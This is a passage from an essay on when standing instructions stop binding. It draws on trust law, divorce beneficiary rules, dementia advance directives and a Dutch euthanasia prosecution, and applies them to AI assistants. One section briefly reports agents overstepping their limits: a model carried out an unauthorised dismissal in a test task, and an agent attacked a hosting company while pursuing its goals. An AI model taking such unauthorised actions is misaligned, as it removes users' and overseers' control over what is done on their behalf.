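Both cases depended on whether the trustees could still achieve the donor's purpose under the existing terms. The San Francisco Foundation could keep making useful grants in Marin indefinitely, even if the money might have done more good elsewhere. The Barnes Foundation persuaded a judge that it might not survive where it was. It also asked for a smaller change, since it would still teach people about the same paintings, whereas the San Francisco Foundation wanted to spend Mrs Buck's money in places she had left out.

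A court may change a founder's terms even when it is still possible to carry them out. When the Corcoran, an art gallery and college in Washington, asked to change its founder's terms, the court found that carrying on was possible but impracticable. Mondaq's *No More Strings Attached* notes that the court required more than inconvenience or difficulty. Since the San Francisco Foundation's case, the Uniform Trust Code has added "wasteful" to the grounds for cy-près. This might have given the foundation a better argument, although a judge could still have decided that useful grants in a rich county were not a waste.

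The strength of the opposition probably mattered too. Marin County, the California attorney general and Mrs Buck's own lawyer all fought the change to her trust. In the Barnes case, Pennsylvania's attorney general supported the trustees, and a group of students could take part only as advisers to the court. Judge Ott complained that the attorney general had deprived him of a balanced presentation and left him to question the finances himself.

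Goldman also points out that outsiders helped create the need for the move by making it a condition of their offer. Without that condition, the trustees would probably never have asked to leave Lower Merion, and a court would almost certainly have refused if they had.

An AI assistant could make both mistakes. Suppose a user has told it to give £20 a month to the local food bank, which then inherits a fortune. The assistant may think that another charity needs the money more, but the instruction still works, so it should at most mention the inheritance to her. If the food bank only moves to a new bank account, the assistant can update the payment details once it has verified them, because that doesn't change her purpose. It should be wary if the supposed change of circumstances is an offer from a company that would profit from the new arrangement.

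Dale suggests that Mrs Buck's will could have avoided the dispute with one more sentence, such as "I intend the Marin-only limitation regardless of the value of my residuary estate". When an assistant asks a user why they want a rule, it could also ask, for example, "Should this continue if the food bank no longer needs the money?"

### Divorce and the forgotten beneficiary

Courts take months to decide what a particular dead person would have wanted. For charitable gifts, *Beyond Donor Intent* proposes that courts instead ask what a reasonable donor would accept. Legislatures have long used a similar shortcut for family property, deciding in advance what most people would want after a marriage, birth or divorce.

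In 1998 Mark Sveen of Minnesota bought life insurance. He named his wife, Kaye Melin, as the beneficiary and his two children from an earlier marriage as the alternates. In 2002 Minnesota passed a law under which divorce automatically cancels a spouse's designation as beneficiary. The couple divorced in 2007. Sveen never changed the policy, and when he died in 2011, both Melin and the children claimed the money.

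In *Sveen et al. v. Melin* (2018), Melin argued that Minnesota couldn't apply the law to a policy older than the law, because the US Constitution forbids states to impair existing contracts. Eight of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices disagreed. Justice Kagan reasoned that most divorced people don't want their insurance money to go to a former spouse, so a policy that still names one more likely reflects neglect than choice. Policyholders can't count on such a choice surviving a divorce anyway, since divorce courts can already reassign insurance. Anyone who does want the former spouse to have the money can name them again by sending the insurer a form.

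The court counted 26 states with similar laws for insurance and pensions, and said that almost all states had cancelled gifts to former spouses in wills since the 1980s. But Cahn (2018), in *Sveen v. Melin*, notes that the court has repeatedly held that federal law overrides such state rules where the two conflict. The same divorce can therefore cancel the beneficiary designation on one policy but not on another.

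Justice Gorsuch, dissenting, thought the majority contradicted itself by treating the law as necessary because people forget about their insurance after a divorce, but harmless because the same people would notice the cancellation and reverse it. Melin had testified that she and Sveen remained friends, paid for their policies from a joint account and had repeatedly agreed to keep each other as beneficiaries. Nobody could prove Sveen's wishes to the standard Minnesota required. Gorsuch would have preferred a law that made insurers tell people they could change their beneficiary, or made courts check that divorcing couples had reviewed their policies.

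To see how much of this objection holds, suppose that 80 of 100 divorced policyholders want the former spouse removed and 20 don't. Suppose also that half of the people the default doesn't suit correct it without a reminder, and 90 per cent do with one. The table shows how many policies would then pay the wrong person.

| Default after divorce | No reminder | Reminder |
|---|---|---|
| The former spouse stays | 40 | 8 |
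| The law removes the former spouse | 10 | 2 |

Automatic cancellation produces fewer errors than leaving the policy alone, even though some people forget to reverse it. A reminder alone produces slightly fewer errors than cancellation alone, which supports Gorsuch's alternatives, and using both produces the fewest. The figure of 10 may be too low, because people who want to keep a former spouse on the policy have already filled in the form once and see no reason to do it again. If only half of policyholders wanted the former spouse removed, the choice of default would make no difference and only the reminder would help.

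An assistant could therefore let an instruction lapse after an event if most people would want that, provided it tells the user and makes the change easy to reverse. After a divorce, it might stop sharing a user's live location with her former husband, tell her, and let her restore it with one tap. It should keep sending him their daughter's school timetable, since separated parents often both need it.

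Even a good default is only a guess about what a particular person wants. The law had to guess about Sveen because he was dead by the time anyone disagreed, but somebody could have asked him during the four years after his divorce. An assistant can still ask its user if she is alive and able to answer. If it suspends an instruction to prevent immediate harm, it should ask her about it as soon as it can.

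## Should an earlier self's instructions bind a later self?

An advance directive is an instruction that someone writes for a time when they can no longer make their own medical decisions. In one kind, the living will, the writer accepts or refuses certain treatments. Many people with advanced dementia can no longer weigh up a treatment, so asking them may not settle whether an old directive still holds.

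Agnieszka Jaworska's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* sets out the usual legal order for making decisions on a patient's behalf. Whoever decides should follow the patient's advance directive if there is one. Otherwise they should try to work out what she would have chosen, and if they know too little about her for that, they should do what is best for her. This order suits patients who have permanently lost consciousness, because they have no present wishes that could conflict with their earlier ones. But a person with dementia may now want to live, even though she once refused the treatment that would keep her alive.

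### Margo and her earlier wishes

*Advance Directives* describes Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom Andrew Firlik met when he was a medical student. He thought she was one of the happiest people he had known. She read mysteries, though her place in the book seemed to jump at random, and she enjoyed hearing the same song again and again.

In his 1993 book *Life's Dominion*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asked what should happen if Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's, had signed a document years earlier refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness once she had the disease. Suppose she now catches pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure.

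Dworkin would have followed the document. He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying oneself and avoiding boredom, from critical interests, which are interests in having what one values come about. An experiential interest ends when the enjoyment does, so there is no point in giving a woman the dolls she loved as a child. But if a sailor cared about his wooden boat, it makes sense to preserve it for his sake even after he dies. Margo's earlier wish not to spend the end of her life with dementia could still matter, even though she no longer has that wish.

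He also thought that her earlier choice had authority over her present wishes, an idea known as precedent autonomy. For Dworkin, autonomy is the ability to act on one's own convictions and character. Someone who has lost that ability altogether can't form new interests as important as her earlier ones, so the earlier ones remain her most important. A patient who can't make a complicated medical decision hasn't necessarily lost it, because she may still run the simpler parts of her life.

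This argument explains well why doctors should respect a Jehovah's Witness's refusal of blood after she loses consciousness. Margo's case depends largely on why she signed. If she believed that life with dementia was degrading however pleasant it felt, her reason still applies. But if she expected to be frightened and miserable, she was wrong about the future, and withholding antibiotics would not serve the interest she was trying to protect.

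### What Margo wants now

The law professor Rebecca Dresser had already argued for the opposite view in 1986. She reasoned that a treatment decision can affect only the patient's present and future, so doctors should consider what the patient can still enjoy or suffer. It may be sad that the patient's earlier wishes went unfulfilled, but nobody can change that now. Antibiotics would let Margo go back to her songs, and without them she would probably die for a conviction she no longer holds.

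Dresser is right that Margo's present happiness counts, but her earlier convictions may still count too. If only present interests counted, doctors could also ignore a Jehovah's Witness's refusal of blood once the patient was unconscious.

Jaworska agrees with Dworkin that a patient's earlier wishes should prevail once she has lost enough capacity, but puts that point later than he does. In a 1999 paper, she separates the ability to value things from the ability to act on those values. A patient with moderate Alzheimer's may still care deeply about her family but remember too little to arrange a visit. Suppose she once refused life-prolonging treatment because she valued independence above everything, but now cares only about her family. Dworkin would follow the refusal, because the patient can no longer run her life by her own values. Jaworska would treat her, because other people can help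 her act on the values she still has.

This is a convincing reply for patients who still value things, but it can be hard to tell who they are. Margo may like her songs without valuing anything in Jaworska's sense, and then the argument doesn't apply to her. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin would protect more patients, because she thinks that anyone who can still make choices and control their experiences has a kind of autonomy that deserves respect. Dworkin's defenders can answer that choosing a song matters much less than acting on a conviction.

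Jaworska also argues that even a patient who no longer values anything may have a stronger claim than their earlier self. A few years of dementia can do only limited damage to the story of a successful life, whereas the patient's survival is at stake now. This seems right for Margo if she signed to protect her life story, though not everyone will agree on how to compare the two interests.

### Is she still the same person?

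Another objection draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that what matters in survival is psychological connection, such as memory, intention and character, and that this connection comes in degrees. Severe dementia breaks many of these connections. On the stricter view that Dresser considered, the patient may be a different person from the one who signed the directive, which would then be one person's order about another's medical care.

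That would have strange consequences outside medicine. A man whose wife developed severe dementia would no longer be married to the woman in the nursing home, and her savings would belong to someone who no longer existed. It also might not defeat the directive. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argued that if the new individual is no longer a person, the earlier one has something like a property right over her, much as people may decide what happens to their corpses. Unlike a corpse, though, Margo can still feel, and she enjoys music.

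Jeff McMahan's version avoids these problems by treating the patient as the same individual throughout. He argues that concern for one's own past or future should weaken as the psychological connections to it weaken. The earlier Margo then has a weaker claim on the later one, but isn't a stranger to her. McMahan still sides with the earlier self if the patient is no longer a person, partly because he thinks someone with severe dementia has no strong interest in continuing to live. Margo's obvious pleasure in her days is a reason to doubt this.

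### How an old refusal can lapse in England

English law respects the earlier choice but allows several exceptions. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, adults can refuse a treatment in advance, and can withdraw the refusal at any time while they still have the capacity to do so. The withdrawal need not be in writing. A refusal that is valid and applies to the treatment has the same effect as one the patient makes today, according to section 26 as given in Mental Health Law Online's *MCA 2005 s26*.

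An advance refusal of life-sustaining treatment must be written, signed and witnessed, and must state that it applies even if life is at risk. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Advance Decisions* (2026) warns that if people miss such requirements, a court may override views that seem clear and strong.

Section 25 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* also lets a refusal of treatment lapse without being withdrawn, if the person has done anything "clearly inconsistent" with it remaining their fixed decision. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* give the example of a former Jehovah's Witness. In a 2003 case, before the Act, a young woman had signed a refusal of blood as a Witness, then became engaged to a Muslim man and promised to return to Islam. When she fell gravely ill and couldn't decide for herself, Justice Munby held that the refusal no longer stood. The form required any revocation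 to be in writing, but he ruled that nobody can make their own refusal irrevocable.

A refusal also doesn't apply if there are reasonable grounds to believe that the person didn't anticipate some current circumstance that would have affected the decision. For example, a patient might have refused a treatment because of side effects that doctors can now prevent. If Margo had written "even if I seem happy", her happiness would be no reason to set the refusal aside, because she had anticipated it. If she hadn't considered that she might be happy, the doctors would have to consider whether this would have changed her mind, which again depends on why she signed.

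The Act is less clear about what happens if Margo seems to welcome the antibiotics. She would need capacity to withdraw her refusal, but section 25 doesn't specify whether behaviour inconsistent with the refusal counts once she has lost capacity. Christie, a legal scholar, thinks the section may work well for cases like the 2003 one but not for cases like Margo's, and wants Parliament to reconsider the wording.

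An assistant could use the second test when it can't reach its user, by considering whether the change would have affected her instruction.

### A euthanasia request in the Netherlands

Dutch law goes further than English law by letting a doctor end a patient's life based on an earlier written request. The doctor avoids punishment only if the request was voluntary and well considered, the patient's suffering is unbearable with no prospect of improvement, and other conditions are met.

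In 2016 a doctor in The Hague relied on an earlier request for euthanasia from a 74-year-old woman with advanced dementia. The woman's mother had spent years in a nursing home with dementia, and the woman didn't want the same for herself. Buijsen's *Mutatis Mutandis … On Euthanasia and Advanced Dementia in the Netherlands* compares the two versions of her directive. The first asked for euthanasia when she was "still somewhat competent" but could no longer live at home with her husband. About a year before her death, she changed this to "when I consider the time right for such".

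*Decisionally incompetent patient without a clear advance directive*, from the Regional Euthanasia Review Committees, describes a patient who often told her family that she wanted to die as her condition worsened, and then began adding "But not now". When her family doctor explained euthanasia, she thought it was going too far. He reminded her that she might have to enter a nursing home, and she replied, "All right, maybe then."

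The woman entered a nursing home seven weeks before her death, and her husband asked the doctor there to carry out her euthanasia directive. The doctor observed her at length and consulted two independent physicians, who supported the decision. The doctor then put a sedative in the woman's coffee without telling her. During the lethal injection the woman sat up, and her family held her while the doctor quickly gave her the rest of the drug.

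The review committee decided that the woman had probably expected to make the final request herself. It thought the doctor should have taken the narrower reading of an ambiguous directive, because death is irreversible, and should have stopped when the woman resisted. A disciplinary board reprimanded the doctor, and an appeal board reduced this to a warning. Prosecutors then brought the first criminal case against a doctor under the 2002 euthanasia law, and the court acquitted her in September 2019 (Asscher and van de Vathorst, 2019, *First prosecution of a Dutch doctor since the Euthanasia Act of 2002*).

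The Dutch Supreme Court (2020) upheld the acquittal. It ruled that a doctor may follow a written request from a patient with advanced dementia if she specifically asked for euthanasia in that situation. The doctor can consider evidence beyond the wording of the request to work out what she meant. But her later words or behaviour can prevent euthanasia if they show that her condition isn't the one she had in mind. The court also accepted that a doctor may sedate a patient beforehand in case she reacts unpredictably.

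The court also set aside the disciplinary decision, because the appeal board had wrongly left no room for interpretation. The Dutch Supreme Court's *Physician permitted to grant a written request for euthanasia* (2020) explains that the case served only to clarify the law, so the result for the doctor didn't change.

Dworkin's argument doesn't clearly support what the doctor did, because the woman's earlier self had left the timing to her later self, who repeatedly answered "not now". The best argument for the doctor is that she plainly dreaded the nursing home, and a strict reading would make her directive useless once she could no longer make a request. Even so, the committee's caution seems right for an irreversible act. Buijsen considers both Supreme Court rulings fundamentally flawed.

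Few doctors act on such directives. According to *No (true) right to die*, six people with advanced dementia received euthanasia based on a directive in 2022, out of 8,720 euthanasia deaths. Another 282 people with dementia received it while they could still ask. *Euthanasia in advanced dementia* examined seven cases in which doctors followed a directive and seven in which they didn't. In all 14 cases, the people involved considered the patient's present wishes as well as the written ones.

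### How long treatment wishes last

An old directive deserves more weight if people rarely change their minds about treatment. Auriemma, Nguyen and colleagues (2014), in *Stability of end-of-life preferences*, reviewed 59 studies that followed people over time. In 17 of the 24 studies with enough data, more than 70 per cent of preferences stayed the same. Refusals of treatment were more stable than requests for it.

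A newer review, *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025), seems to contradict this. It covered 25 studies with 5,711 patients, and in 10 of the studies, more than half of the patients changed at least one goal or preference.

Part of the difference comes from how often researchers ask. Suppose a patient's view about resuscitation never changes, but she gives the opposite answer one time in ten because she is tired or misunderstands the question. The chance that her answers differ is 18 per cent with two interviews and 52 per cent with seven. Murali and colleagues found more change in studies with more interviews, about 7 percentage points for each extra one. Some of this is probably real change that researchers miss when they ask only twice, but counting changed answers can't separate it from noise.

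Wishes can shift quickly in serious illness. *The stability of treatment preferences* asked 104 patients with advanced cancer whether they preferred life-prolonging or comfort care. After a month, 81 per cent gave the same answer. Over follow-up of up to three months, however, 32 per cent changed their answer at least once, and not all in the same direction.

The psychologist Peter Ditto and his colleagues found that some changes in people's treatment wishes are temporary. They interviewed 401 people over 65 once a year, and spoke again to 88 of them about two weeks after a hospital stay. These patients wanted less life-sustaining treatment than before, but several months later their wishes had nearly returned to the earlier level. A directive signed within two weeks of leaving hospital might therefore record a wish that soon passes. Someone who has just come home from hospital should probably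 review an old directive then and again a few months later.

People also revise their views about severe health conditions. *Elderly people's decisions about end-of-life medical treatment may change over time* summarises a study by Lockhart, Ditto and colleagues in which older adults rated conditions such as coma and chronic uncontrolled pain. For four of the five most severe conditions, between a quarter and a third of those who first rated the condition worse than death later rated it better than death.

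The strongest evidence of stability comes from people who already have directives. *Stability of end-of-life preferences in relation to health status and life-events* (van Wijmen, Pasman and colleagues, 2018) followed 5,726 of them in the Netherlands for six years. After an illness, a death in the family or another life event, about 97 to 98 per cent reported that their wishes were the same or stronger. But the researchers asked people whether their wishes had changed and didn't compare their answers over time, so anyone who had forgotten an earlier view would have reported no change. Many participants also belonged to a right-to-die association and probably held firmer views than most people.

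These studies rely on people who can answer questions about treatment, so they can't show how often someone like Margo would still agree with her directive.

### Instructions meant to resist a change of mind

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths. He told his crew to plug their ears with wax and tie him to the mast, and to tie him tighter if he begged them to let him go. A Ulysses contract is an instruction like this, meant to bind a later self. For example, someone with bipolar disorder might ask doctors to admit him to hospital during his next manic episode even if he objects.

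The manic patient will probably recover, and can then decide whether the doctors were right to follow his earlier plan. Margo will not recover, so nobody can expect her to approve afterwards. This difference is a problem for *Autonomy and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives*, which argues that respecting people's autonomy means honouring only their present desires. The paper treats temporary incompetence as a counterargument to answer. If only present desires mattered, the manic patient's objection would outweigh the plan he made when well and would probably return to.

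A later request should override an ordinary preference, but not an instruction the user gave to guard against that request. Suppose one user tells an assistant to leave wine off his weekly shopping because he no longer likes it, and later asks for a bottle. The request is good evidence that his taste has changed, so the assistant should order the wine. Another user is trying to stop drinking and tells her assistant, "Don't let me order alcohol, even if I ask." When she asks for wine on a Friday night, she is doing what she expected to do, and her instruction would be useless if the assistant let the request cancel it.

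When a user gives a standing instruction, the assistant should find out whether she wants it to override her later requests, perhaps by asking, "If you ask me for wine later, should I refuse?" Unless she clearly says yes, the assistant should treat the instruction as an ordinary preference. Otherwise it could refuse a capable adult's request because of a guess about what she meant months ago.

Even a Ulysses contract can lapse when circumstances change. Section 25 helps to distinguish such a change from the temptation the user foresaw. A craving on Friday night doesn't count as a change, because she wrote the instruction to deal with it. But if she gave up alcohol only because she was taking medication, and she has finished the course, her reason for the instruction no longer applies. The assistant could check this with her the next morning, when she is less likely to be looking for an excuse.

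A permanent lock would be hard to justify, because someone who wants a drink is usually still capable of deciding. English law lets a capable person withdraw even a refusal of life-saving treatment at any time. A better compromise would be to let her cancel the instruction whenever she liked, with the change taking effect after 24 hours. She could still buy a drink at a shop, but the assistant would have followed her original instruction.

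Britain's GAMSTOP scheme, which lets people bar themselves from gambling websites, is stricter. They choose a minimum period, such as six months or five years, and can't cancel before it ends. After that they can cancel, but the bar stays in place until they ask to lift it and wait another day.

The user who is trying to stop drinking could set a similar date. She needs such a date more than most users, because her assistant has to ignore the requests that would normally show a rule is outdated. It could ask her on a Sunday morning every few months whether she wants to keep the rule.

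## Who should decide that an instruction has lapsed, and what should happen then?

The woman with the 10 o'clock rule can end it whenever she likes, so if her assistant suspects that the rule has lapsed, she should normally decide. But the assistant still has to handle any nine o'clock invitation that arrives before she answers, and she may never answer. The table shows what the assistant could do if she has mentioned that her daughter now takes the bus.

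| Option | What the assistant does | If she still wants the rule | If the rule has lapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey | Declines the invitation | Right result | She loses the meeting and doesn't know |
| Obey and mention it | Declines and tells her why | Right result, with a message to read | She may lose this meeting but can end the rule |
| Ask first | Leaves the invitation open and asks her | She spends a few seconds answering | She can take the meeting |
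| Suspend the rule | Stores the rule but shows her every early invitation | She has to decline them herself until she restores it | She can take any of the meetings |
| Delete the rule | Removes it and treats her mornings as free | Meetings clash with the school run | Right result |

When an instruction may have lapsed, the assistant can obey it and mention it to the user. This works well if the user can easily reverse the action, for example by accepting a declined invitation later that day, but badly if the opportunity disappears, as with the last ticket for a concert. The assistant could instead ask first, which delays one reply. Suspending a rule about early invitations would change how the assistant treats all of them until the user restores the rule.

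### Should a rule last until the user withdraws it?

If the rule lasts until the woman withdraws it, she knows what the assistant will do with Tuesday's invitation, so she can promise her colleague abroad that she will be free to read his drafts. If it lapses whenever the assistant has enough evidence, she has to guess what the assistant has read and how it interpreted that material. Predictability is worth much less if she has forgotten the rule. Illingworth had no plans that relied on his peer-review rule, because he had forgotten it.

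The woman is also in charge of her own calendar and doesn't owe the assistant a good reason for her rules. The assistant overrules her if it drops a rule she still wants, but it also goes against her wishes if it keeps applying one she no longer wants. Asking her respects her authority in both cases.

The assistant's poor judgement is another reason to keep rules in force. Even the best unaided model in the original *STALE* tests got nearly half the questions wrong. Other people could take advantage of an assistant that drops rules too readily. A salesman who wants a nine o'clock slot could write, "I hear you're free in the mornings now." These are strong objections to letting the assistant delete rules, but if it asks the user instead, an unnecessary question takes only a few seconds to answer.

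One objection is that the woman made the rule so she could take her child to school, so declining early meetings once she no longer does may help nobody. The best reply is that the assistant may be wrong about her purpose, or she may have found another use for her mornings. Another objection is that users don't withdraw rules they have forgotten, so a rule that only they can end may last for years. A reminder would address this and still leave the decision to her.

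Both sides can therefore accept asking, and they disagree mainly about what the assistant should do when it gets no answer or seems sure enough not to need one. A rough calculation suggests that it will seldom be that sure. In the earlier example, a meeting during the school run did nine times as much harm as an empty slot. Suppose the empty slot does 1 unit of harm and a question does 0.05. If *q* is the chance that the rule has lapsed, the expected harm is *q* for obeying it, 9(1 − *q*) for dropping it, and 0.05 for asking. Asking then does the least harm whenever *q* is between 5 and 99.4 per cent. If a question does four times as much harm, the range is still 20 to 97.8 per cent. This assumes that she answers in time and thinks about her answer.

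If the assistant can't reach her, it should obey the rule unless the chance that she still wants it is below one in ten. Suppose that chance starts at 90 per cent, and that her remark about the bus is ten times as likely if she no longer wants the rule as if she does. The odds that she still wants it fall from 9:1 to 9:10, which is a 47 per cent chance. This is a good reason to ask her but not to drop the rule. To justify dropping it without an answer, the evidence would have to be more than 81 times as likely if she no longer wanted the rule as if she did.

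### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

Both companies publish a document describing how their models should behave. Under the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which the company has since replaced, an instruction stops applying if a later message with the same authority contradicts it, overrides it or "otherwise makes it irrelevant", for example by changing the context. The remark about the bus could count as such a message.

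If it's unclear whether the user has changed the subject, the model should lean towards assuming that the earlier context still matters. It can use the time between messages as a clue. These rules don't give an age at which a model should start to doubt an instruction, so if the woman never mentions the bus, her rule continues.

The 2025 version also told models to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording, but not to pursue goals that the user's instructions don't state or logically imply. If a user is having trouble with a colleague, for example, the assistant can suggest what to say but shouldn't message the colleague itself. When an instruction seems to conflict with what the user otherwise wants, the model should lean towards asking before it does anything that could have bad consequences. Text in an email has no authority by default, so the salesman's message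 could inform the assistant but couldn't change a rule.

Hints from context could override some of OpenAI's default rules, while others required an explicit instruction. For instance, a request to talk like a realistic pirate was enough to set aside the default against swearing. An assistant could sort a user's stored preferences and instructions in the same way. Three orders for tea might be enough to override "she likes coffee", but a ban on sharing her address should stand until she explicitly withdraws it.

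OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address, while staying faithful to what people intend. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection covers how past conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of people's intentions and preferences.

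Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes an example in which a model helps someone compare job offers. The model can use priorities the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes these assumptions visible and lets the person correct them. Following a stored preference and telling the user about it would work for old preferences as well as recent ones. It offers less protection when an assistant acts alone, because the assistant may turn down an interview overnight, before the user reads the explanation.

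In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new Model Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what a model should do in hard cases. OpenAI admits that its current models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

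Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) generally favours good judgement over strict rules, because rules can produce bad results when they no longer serve their goal. But it favours clear rules where mistakes would be severe, where the model's judgement may be unreliable, or where flexibility would encourage manipulation. By that standard, an assistant could be fairly flexible about a rule on email greetings, but not about a rule on who may be given a user's address.

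Claude should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally" and ask when there is "genuine ambiguity". If someone asks it to fix one bug in a program, it should point out any others it notices but not necessarily fix them. Similarly, if it doubts that a standing instruction still applies, it could follow the instruction and mention the doubt.

Anthropic lists what Claude should consider when interpreting a request, including the user's immediate wishes, deeper goals, unstated standards, autonomy and wellbeing, but not the age of the request. Immediate wishes are what the user wants from the current interaction, so the term doesn't quite fit a rule someone saved in another conversation a year ago.

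### Why prohibitions should be harder to end than permissions

If a permission lapses too early, the assistant usually just has to ask for it again, but if a prohibition lapses too early, the assistant may cause the harm the rule was meant to prevent.

OpenAI's 2025 rules for agents reflect half of this difference. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a principle introduced in September 2025 has an agent and its user agree on the scope of what the agent may do by itself. In the October 2025 version, "Every scope must include a shutdown timer". The agent must stay within the agreed limits, even if going beyond them seems to be in the user's interest. When the timer runs out, the agent has to stop until the user confirms a new agreement. OpenAI put a timer on the agent's authority to act, but not on the limits.

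An assistant may also be biased when it judges whether either kind of rule has lapsed. Developers train assistants to complete tasks, which is easier if a prohibition has lapsed or a permission hasn't. Wrongly assuming either leads the assistant to do more than the user wants. A designer can compensate by making it easy for permissions to lapse and hard for prohibitions to.

The evidence for such a motive is mixed. GPT-5.5 carried out an unauthorised dismissal in one of the *HANDBOOK.md* tasks. CNA cites an attack by an OpenAI agent on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as an example of how models can break rules while pursuing their goals. But neither case shows that an agent convinced itself that a rule had expired. Nakayashiki's agents made the opposite mistake and usually obeyed a ban that had been withdrawn.

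Some rules combine a prohibition and a permission. "No meetings before 10" forbids the assistant to book early meetings and permits it to decline them on the user's behalf. If the assistant doubts that the rule still applies, it can keep to the prohibition but stop using the permission, leaving early invitations for the user to answer, which is also the result under agency law.

#### When an old prohibition blocks urgent help

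Suppose a user quarrelled with her brother and told her assistant, "Never tell him where I am." They made up a year ago and have since been on holiday together twice, and she has forgotten the rule. One evening her watch detects a fall on a country path. She doesn't respond, and her brother lives five minutes away. An assistant that never makes exceptions to a prohibition would keep her location from him, even though she would almost certainly want his help.

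The assistant should first call emergency services, if it can, because the rule doesn't forbid that. If help is far away, it should also tell her brother where she is. It doesn't have to decide that the rule has lapsed, because a single exception is enough. The rule can stay in force until she is well enough to say whether she still wants it.

The answer would be different if the rule were about a violent former partner. A few friendly messages would be weak evidence that she now trusted him, since he could have pressured her into writing them, and giving him her location could put her in more danger. So it makes sense for an assistant to keep following a prohibition that may have lapsed, but it has to make exceptions in emergencies when the evidence is strong and the person can't answer.

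Letting a permission expire can also do more than inconvenience the user with a question. If an assistant's permission to reorder insulin expires while the user is too ill to read her messages, she may run out. The assistant should ask her to renew the permission well before it expires, and she could agree in advance to one more order if she doesn't reply.

### A procedure for doubtful rules

An assistant could follow these steps when a rule reaches its review date or when new information casts doubt on it.

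1. Check who set the rule. If it was somebody other than the user, send the question to that person. If the assistant inferred the rule, treat it as a guess and drop it on weaker evidence.
2. Work out what would change if the rule lapsed. Consider whether the assistant could then do more or less, and whether anyone's safety, money or privacy depends on the rule. If the user made it to resist her own later requests (a Ulysses contract), a request to break it isn't evidence that it has lapsed.
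3. Weigh the evidence. The user's own statement that the reason has gone counts for most, and a message from somebody else counts for less. If there is only the rule's age to go on, keep following it and ask at the review date.
4. Ask, if an answer could arrive in time and is worth the interruption, and hold the action in the meantime if waiting does little harm. If the stakes are too low to justify a question, follow the rule and mention it.
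5. If no answer arrives in time, choose the action that is easier to undo. This usually means no longer using a doubtful permission but continuing to respect a doubtful prohibition. Depart from this only to prevent serious and immediate harm, and only for that occasion.
6. Tell the user what happened and record it. The assistant may suspend a rule, but only the person who set it should be able to delete it. The exception is a preference that the assistant inferred.

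Too many questions in the fourth step would undermine the procedure. OpenAI warned in 2025 that asking people to confirm trivial actions could train them to approve everything.

#### The 10 o'clock rule

The woman set this rule herself, and nobody's safety depends on it now if her daughter takes the bus. The assistant has no evidence that the rule has lapsed until she mentions the bus, so it declines early meetings until then or until the review in July, whichever comes first. Once she mentions it, the assistant leaves the next nine o'clock invitation unanswered and asks, "Your daughter takes the bus now. Should I still keep your mornings free until 10?"

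If the organiser needs a reply that evening and the user hasn't answered the assistant, it can reply that she will confirm in the morning. This keeps the meeting possible without committing her to it. If the organiser can't wait, the assistant should let the invitation expire and tell the user that it did.

#### An allergy

A user told her assistant two years ago that she was allergic to penicillin. An email from a clinic now reports a negative allergy test. The evidence looks strong, but the assistant may have misread the email, which could concern another drug or another family member.

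An allergy is a fact, and the user can't end it by changing her mind. She can correct an obvious mistake, such as a test result that belongs to her son, but otherwise a doctor is better placed to decide whether to remove the warning. Until a doctor decides, the assistant should keep the warning on medical forms and add a note about the test.

#### A permission to spend money

Suppose a user has allowed an assistant to pay a cleaning company up to £100 a month. An invoice then arrives from a company with a similar name and a new bank account. The cleaning company could have been taken over, or the invoice could be fraudulent, and the user may not be able to get a payment back. The assistant should hold the payment and ask the user, even if the permission has six months left. If she doesn't answer, it should leave the invoice unpaid and remind her before the due date.

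OpenAI avoids standing permissions in ChatGPT Wallet, a payment feature it introduced on 13 November 2026. According to OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release*, the user reviews the merchant, items, total and card before each purchase, then approves the payment with a method such as a face or fingerprint scan, so no old permission can go stale. But a user who approves the same £40 grocery order every week may stop reading the details, so a limited permission with an end date could be safer for regular payments. The agreements in OpenAI's 2025 rules had fields for a maximum cost and a latest time, which would suit such a permission.

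#### An employer's rule for many users

An employer might set up an assistant for its staff and tell it not to discuss a planned merger. If an employee later says the merger is public and asks about it, the employee may be right but has no authority to end the employer's rule. The public announcement may also cover only part of what the employer wanted to keep private.

If the assistant decided separately in each conversation whether the rule had lapsed, the rule would hold for some staff and not for others. If 500 employees each had ten relevant conversations a day and the assistant wrongly treated the rule as lapsed in only 1 per cent of them, it would break the rule 50 times a day.

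Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to assume that the business that set it up isn't watching the conversation. Claude should usually follow that business's instructions if they plausibly have a legitimate reason, even an unstated one. For example, an airline might forbid its assistant to discuss the weather. A new employee given the same instruction would probably guess that the airline doesn't want to seem to be predicting flight delays, and would tell a customer that they couldn't discuss it.

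The assistant should tell the employee that it can't discuss the merger, then send one question to whoever manages the system. That person's answer settles the matter for all 500 users, so the question is worth a minute of their time. The employer should name a contact for such questions when it sets the rule, or the assistant will have nobody to ask.

An employer's outdated rule can also put people in danger. Suppose a manufacturer told its assistant to have customers restart a heater by holding down a button, then recalled the heater because doing this can cause a fire. The assistant should stop giving that advice as soon as it learns of the recall, without waiting for the manufacturer to reply. This is consistent with the constitution, which gives businesses less benefit of the doubt as the potential for harm rises.

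### A record that makes a lapse reversible

If an assistant suspends the 10 o'clock rule by mistake, the woman can restore it only if the assistant has kept a record of it. The record should include her exact words, her reason for the rule, the evidence that it had lapsed (such as the remark about the bus, with its date), and whether she or the assistant decided to suspend it.

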